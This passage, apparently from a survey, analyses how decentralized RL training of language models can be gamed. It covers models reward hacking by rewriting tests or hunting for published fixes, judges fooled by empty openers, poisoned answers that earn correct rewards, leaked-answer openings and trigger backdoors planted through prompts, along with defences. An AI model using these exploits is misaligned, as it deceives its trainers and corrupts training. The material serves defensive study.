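Both corrections rely on average error rates, so they offer little protection against a worker who looks for wrong answers that the check accepts and submits only those.

A wrong program can also pass its unit tests. Suppose a program fails on 1 percent of possible inputs and each test uses a random input. It would pass all 107 tests in a typical set from Chambon and colleagues' work 34 percent of the time. Adding the 119 extra tests they wrote would reduce this to 10 percent. Real tests target likely mistakes, so they should catch more errors than random ones, but passing them doesn't prove that a program is correct.

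### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Checking only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. A model can get the correct answer, 1/4, by crossing out the two sixes in 16/64. For *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected answers from many models to 2,500 problems in science, mathematics and engineering. Human experts found that 16.98 percent of the answers had a correct result but a flawed derivation.

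The researchers built a benchmark to test whether automatic checks notice such flaws. They started with more than 7 million problems, mainly from university textbooks and exams, and removed those without a single checkable answer and those whose official answer none of three leading models could reproduce. Various models answered the remaining problems. GPT-OSS-120B judged each answer eight times, and the researchers kept only the answers on which its verdicts differed. For each of the final 2,530 samples, eighteen experts recorded whether the result was correct and whether the reasoning supported it. Because these answers are hard to judge, they probably include more lucky guesses than ordinary training data does.

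Math Verify, the rule-based tool described earlier, judged 67.7 percent of the final answers correctly. CompassVerifier-32B, a model built to verify answers, judged 88.7 percent correctly, but its accuracy fell to 73.3 percent when the derivation also had to be sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on this stricter measure, with 88.6 percent. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering also scored higher than CompassVerifier-32B, at 81.4 percent, despite having an eighth of the parameters.

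Checking the derivation also improved training. Qwen3-14B-Base gained 7 to 9 points more on three sets of competition problems when a correct result earned a reward only if the reasoning supported it. The quality of the judge may explain why this worked when AI judges did poorly in Cai and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues found a close linear relationship between a verifier's accuracy on their benchmark and the improvement it produced in training.

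Trusted nodes can therefore reduce lucky guesses by switching to a capable AI judge, but not by rerunning a check that ignores the reasoning.

### Outputs that exploit the check

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. A model can learn it by trial and error on honest workers' machines, and a dishonest worker can submit reward-hacking outputs deliberately. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a model write access to its grading code in order to study reward hacking. The model replaced the tests with print statements that always succeeded. The researchers note that restricting access to the tests is a simpler remedy than their own method, which works on the model's internal representations.

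If a worker's model has altered only the worker's copy of the tests, a trusted node will catch the change by running its own copy. But if the exploit is in the submitted program, it also runs on the trusted node. The program may return stored answers for test inputs it recognizes, or exit early in a way that the check counts as success. The rerun applies the same check to the same program with the same tests, so it gives the same false pass. If the worker also reported a pass, the matching results make the worker look honest.

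Organizers can prevent some of these exploits by comparing the program's outputs with the expected ones on a separate machine. Changing the test files or faking a successful exit then achieves nothing. Trusted scoring also lets organizers hide the tests, which makes stored answers much less useful because nobody can store answers to unknown inputs. Hiding the tests achieves little if they come from a public dataset.

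Models will look for other shortcuts when the tests are secure. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with three attempts at each. The environment had no network access, and Gui had removed later versions of the code from the projects' histories. Nearly every model still tried to find the published fix instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. They searched the version history, then its internal storage, then the rest of the disk. Gui suggests that they learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

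A patch copied from a published fix passes the official tests because it is correct. Rerunning the tests confirms the reward, and training then reinforces searching for answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that agents passed tests this way, in one case by downloading a newer version of the project's source code. The paper's remedy was to isolate the training containers from the network and audit rollouts during training. Organizers can't enforce such isolation on a worker's machine, which is another reason to host environments on trusted machines.

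*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tasks with planted loopholes, where a program can detect with certainty whether a model has used one. Organizers could give the model a few of these tasks between training steps to see whether it is learning to cheat. This would reveal exploits similar to the planted ones but could miss new kinds.

AI judges also have weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the model stopped solving problems and wrote only short openers such as "Solution". The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, kept rewarding these openers even though it had a reference solution for comparison. Some judges accepted even a single colon. The researchers made judges more resistant by fine-tuning them on additional data, but the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists many other ways to influence a verdict, including hidden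 instructions, characters inserted into words, and emojis.

Running a second judge from another developer would catch more than running the same one twice, but it wouldn't catch everything, because judges across model families are vulnerable to empty openers.

### Harmful text with a true reward

Blagoev and colleagues devised attacks in which both the answers and the rewards can be correct. The attacker adds unwanted content to an otherwise good solution. The reward check ignores the addition, and training reinforces it along with the rest of the answer.

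Blagoev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics and on maths problems that the models solve by writing Python programs. One of the four nodes was malicious, and the honest nodes computed every reward themselves. The researchers repeated each experiment five times and measured how often the honest models reproduced the unwanted behaviour within 100 rounds.

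| Attack | What the attacker added | Effect on honest models | Token-probability check | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | The phrase "Hail to the Thief" at the start of the reasoning | Almost 100% of answers contained it | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| False arithmetic | The claim that 2 and 2 make 5, with the correct final answer | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Stopped it only after about round 50 |
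| Inserted code | A library that the attacker might control | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Length | Nothing, but the attacker chose unusually long correct answers | Answers more than twice as long | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The false-arithmetic figure understates the damage because it excludes other wrong results that honest models sometimes wrote, such as 2 + 2 = 3. The attacker's answers ended correctly, but the honest models often carried the error through to a wrong final answer. Their accuracy dropped on new problems that required adding or multiplying 2 and 2. The library in the code attack performed only basic arithmetic, but its owner could add harmful functions after people had started using the model.

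An attacker that controls a whole group can strengthen the poisoning without forging a reward. If only one of 12 answers is correct, and it is the poisoned one, its advantage is +3.32. If six are correct and all six are poisoned, each gets +1, for a total of 6. Blagoev and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker fill half the group with poisoned answers and the other half with gibberish, which correctly earns a reward of 0. Spreading each group over several workers keeps one worker from controlling all of it. In their tests, a small share of malicious answers then had little effect, while an attacker with whole groups remained effective.

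Withholding the answer key from the attacker did not weaken the text and length attacks. The attacker generated several solutions to each problem, took the most common answer as correct, and added the unwanted content to a solution with that answer. With 3-billion-parameter models, most attacks took longer, but success rates still exceeded 50 percent after 20 rounds.

### Two defences and what they miss

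The first defence in the table runs the model over each submitted answer and requires every token to be among the 50 most probable at its position. An unrelated phrase or an unfamiliar library fails this test. A wrong digit after "2 + 2 =" can pass, because the model gives some probability to other digits.

The second defence used a 14-billion-parameter judge to check answers for errors and irrelevant or malicious content, and gave rejected answers a reward of 0. The judge accepted only 1.5 percent of the answers with false arithmetic and 3.8 percent of those with inserted text, but it rejected about a quarter of the honest, high-quality solutions. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96 percent of the honest solutions, but it also accepted 37 percent of the answers with inserted text, often failing to flag that text as irrelevant.

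The judge needed to write out its criticism before deciding. Without this step, the 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 86 percent of the answers with inserted text. Organizers would therefore have to run a judge about nine times the size of the trained model on every answer and let it write at length. Using the trained model as its own judge failed because it learned to accept everything.

Neither defence stopped the length attack. The attacker ran the current model 80 times on each question and submitted the longest of the answers with the highest reward. The current model wrote the whole answer, so a proof that the right model was used would also pass. A limit on answer length reduces the damage but cuts off some honest answers.

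Blagoev and colleagues suggest that publishing each node's random seed and making the arithmetic repeatable would let others verify exactly how a node generated its text. The organizers would also have to assign the seeds. Otherwise, an attacker could try 80 seeds and publish the one that gave the longest answer.

### Answers leaked into the opening

Grail's miners edited the first few tokens of an answer to include the solution or a strong hint, then had the model complete the text. Ordinary validation missed this. Templar Research reports that answers became much shorter, because the model no longer had to work through the problem.

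The validators recomputed the rewards but found nothing wrong, because the answers were correct. The model proof also passed, because it shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model chose each token. A miner could therefore write the whole answer with a smaller model and then run the correct model over it to produce the proof.

The motive was probably money, since shorter answers take less time to generate. The trainer's ranking favours short successful answers, so it would also have tended to select these. Training on these answers teaches the model to state a result that it couldn't yet have worked out.

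Templar Research responded by checking the probability that the correct model assigns to each submitted token. It found that the most useful signal was the 10th percentile of these probabilities. Edited text and text from a smaller model both contain more tokens to which the correct model assigns low probability. The validator checks the whole answer to detect a different model, and separately checks the opening to detect leaked answers.

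Honest answers sometimes contain unlikely tokens too, so the validator bans a miner only if a significant fraction of its sampled rollouts fail within a window. A miner could therefore leak answers into a small number of rollouts without being banned.

### Poisoned tasks

Organizers also have to control the tasks. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) call GRPO with rule-based rewards essentially robust to poisoned preference data (people's choices between answers) because it uses none. They assume centralized training, and they name the attacks by Blagoev and colleagues as an exception that falls outside this assumption.

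*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also poison this kind of training through the prompts. The researchers left the reward check unchanged and added 200 prompts, about 2 percent of the training data, that tied success on an ordinary task to complying with a harmful request. When the task was mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model then gave harmful answers to 67.1 percent of test requests containing a secret trigger, compared with 15.6 percent after clean training. Its mathematics score was nearly the same, at 65.0 versus 64.7 percent.

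Grail and INTELLECT-2 assigned tasks from the organizers' own data, which prevents this unless the dataset itself is poisoned. It is possible in a system like SAPO, where nodes broadcast their own questions.

An attacker who controls the environment also doesn't need to falsify rewards, as with the invented tool outputs described earlier. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) demonstrates this in robotics, where a malicious simulator planted a hidden behaviour in the trained system even though it could neither read nor change the rewards.

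### What reruns still achieve

Someone who favours trusted reruns can accept all these results and still argue that reruns remove the easiest attack. A worker can forge a reward by changing one number, even if the text it submits is nonsense. When trusted nodes compute the rewards, the attacker must submit something that passes the check. This adds little difficulty on easy problems, where taking the most common answer is often enough, but a lot on problems that the model rarely solves, where a forged success also gets its largest advantage.

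The other part of the argument is that the remaining attacks leave evidence in the text that a search could find, such as a repeated phrase or an unfamiliar library. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on models for command-line work, describes audits of commands, tool outputs and submitted solutions. The developers exclude confirmed cases of reward hacking from training and use them to improve their blocking rules. Such audits are less reliable in a decentralized run if workers supply the tool outputs, because a dishonest worker can hide the evidence.

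Evidence in the text can still be hard to recognize. False arithmetic looks like an honest mistake, and the imported library may be harmless when the auditor inspects it. In the length attack, no single answer is suspicious. Organizers could compare the average length of workers' answers to similar tasks, but an attacker could make the difference hard to spot by choosing only slightly longer answers each time.

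If the organizers keep the rollout text, they can also search it later, once somebody notices that the model has picked up a strange habit. They could find out which worker introduced the habit and when, and decide how far back to restart training. At 4 bytes per token, 4,096 rollouts of 6,000 tokens take up about 98 megabytes, so a thousand steps of that size would fit on an ordinary disk.
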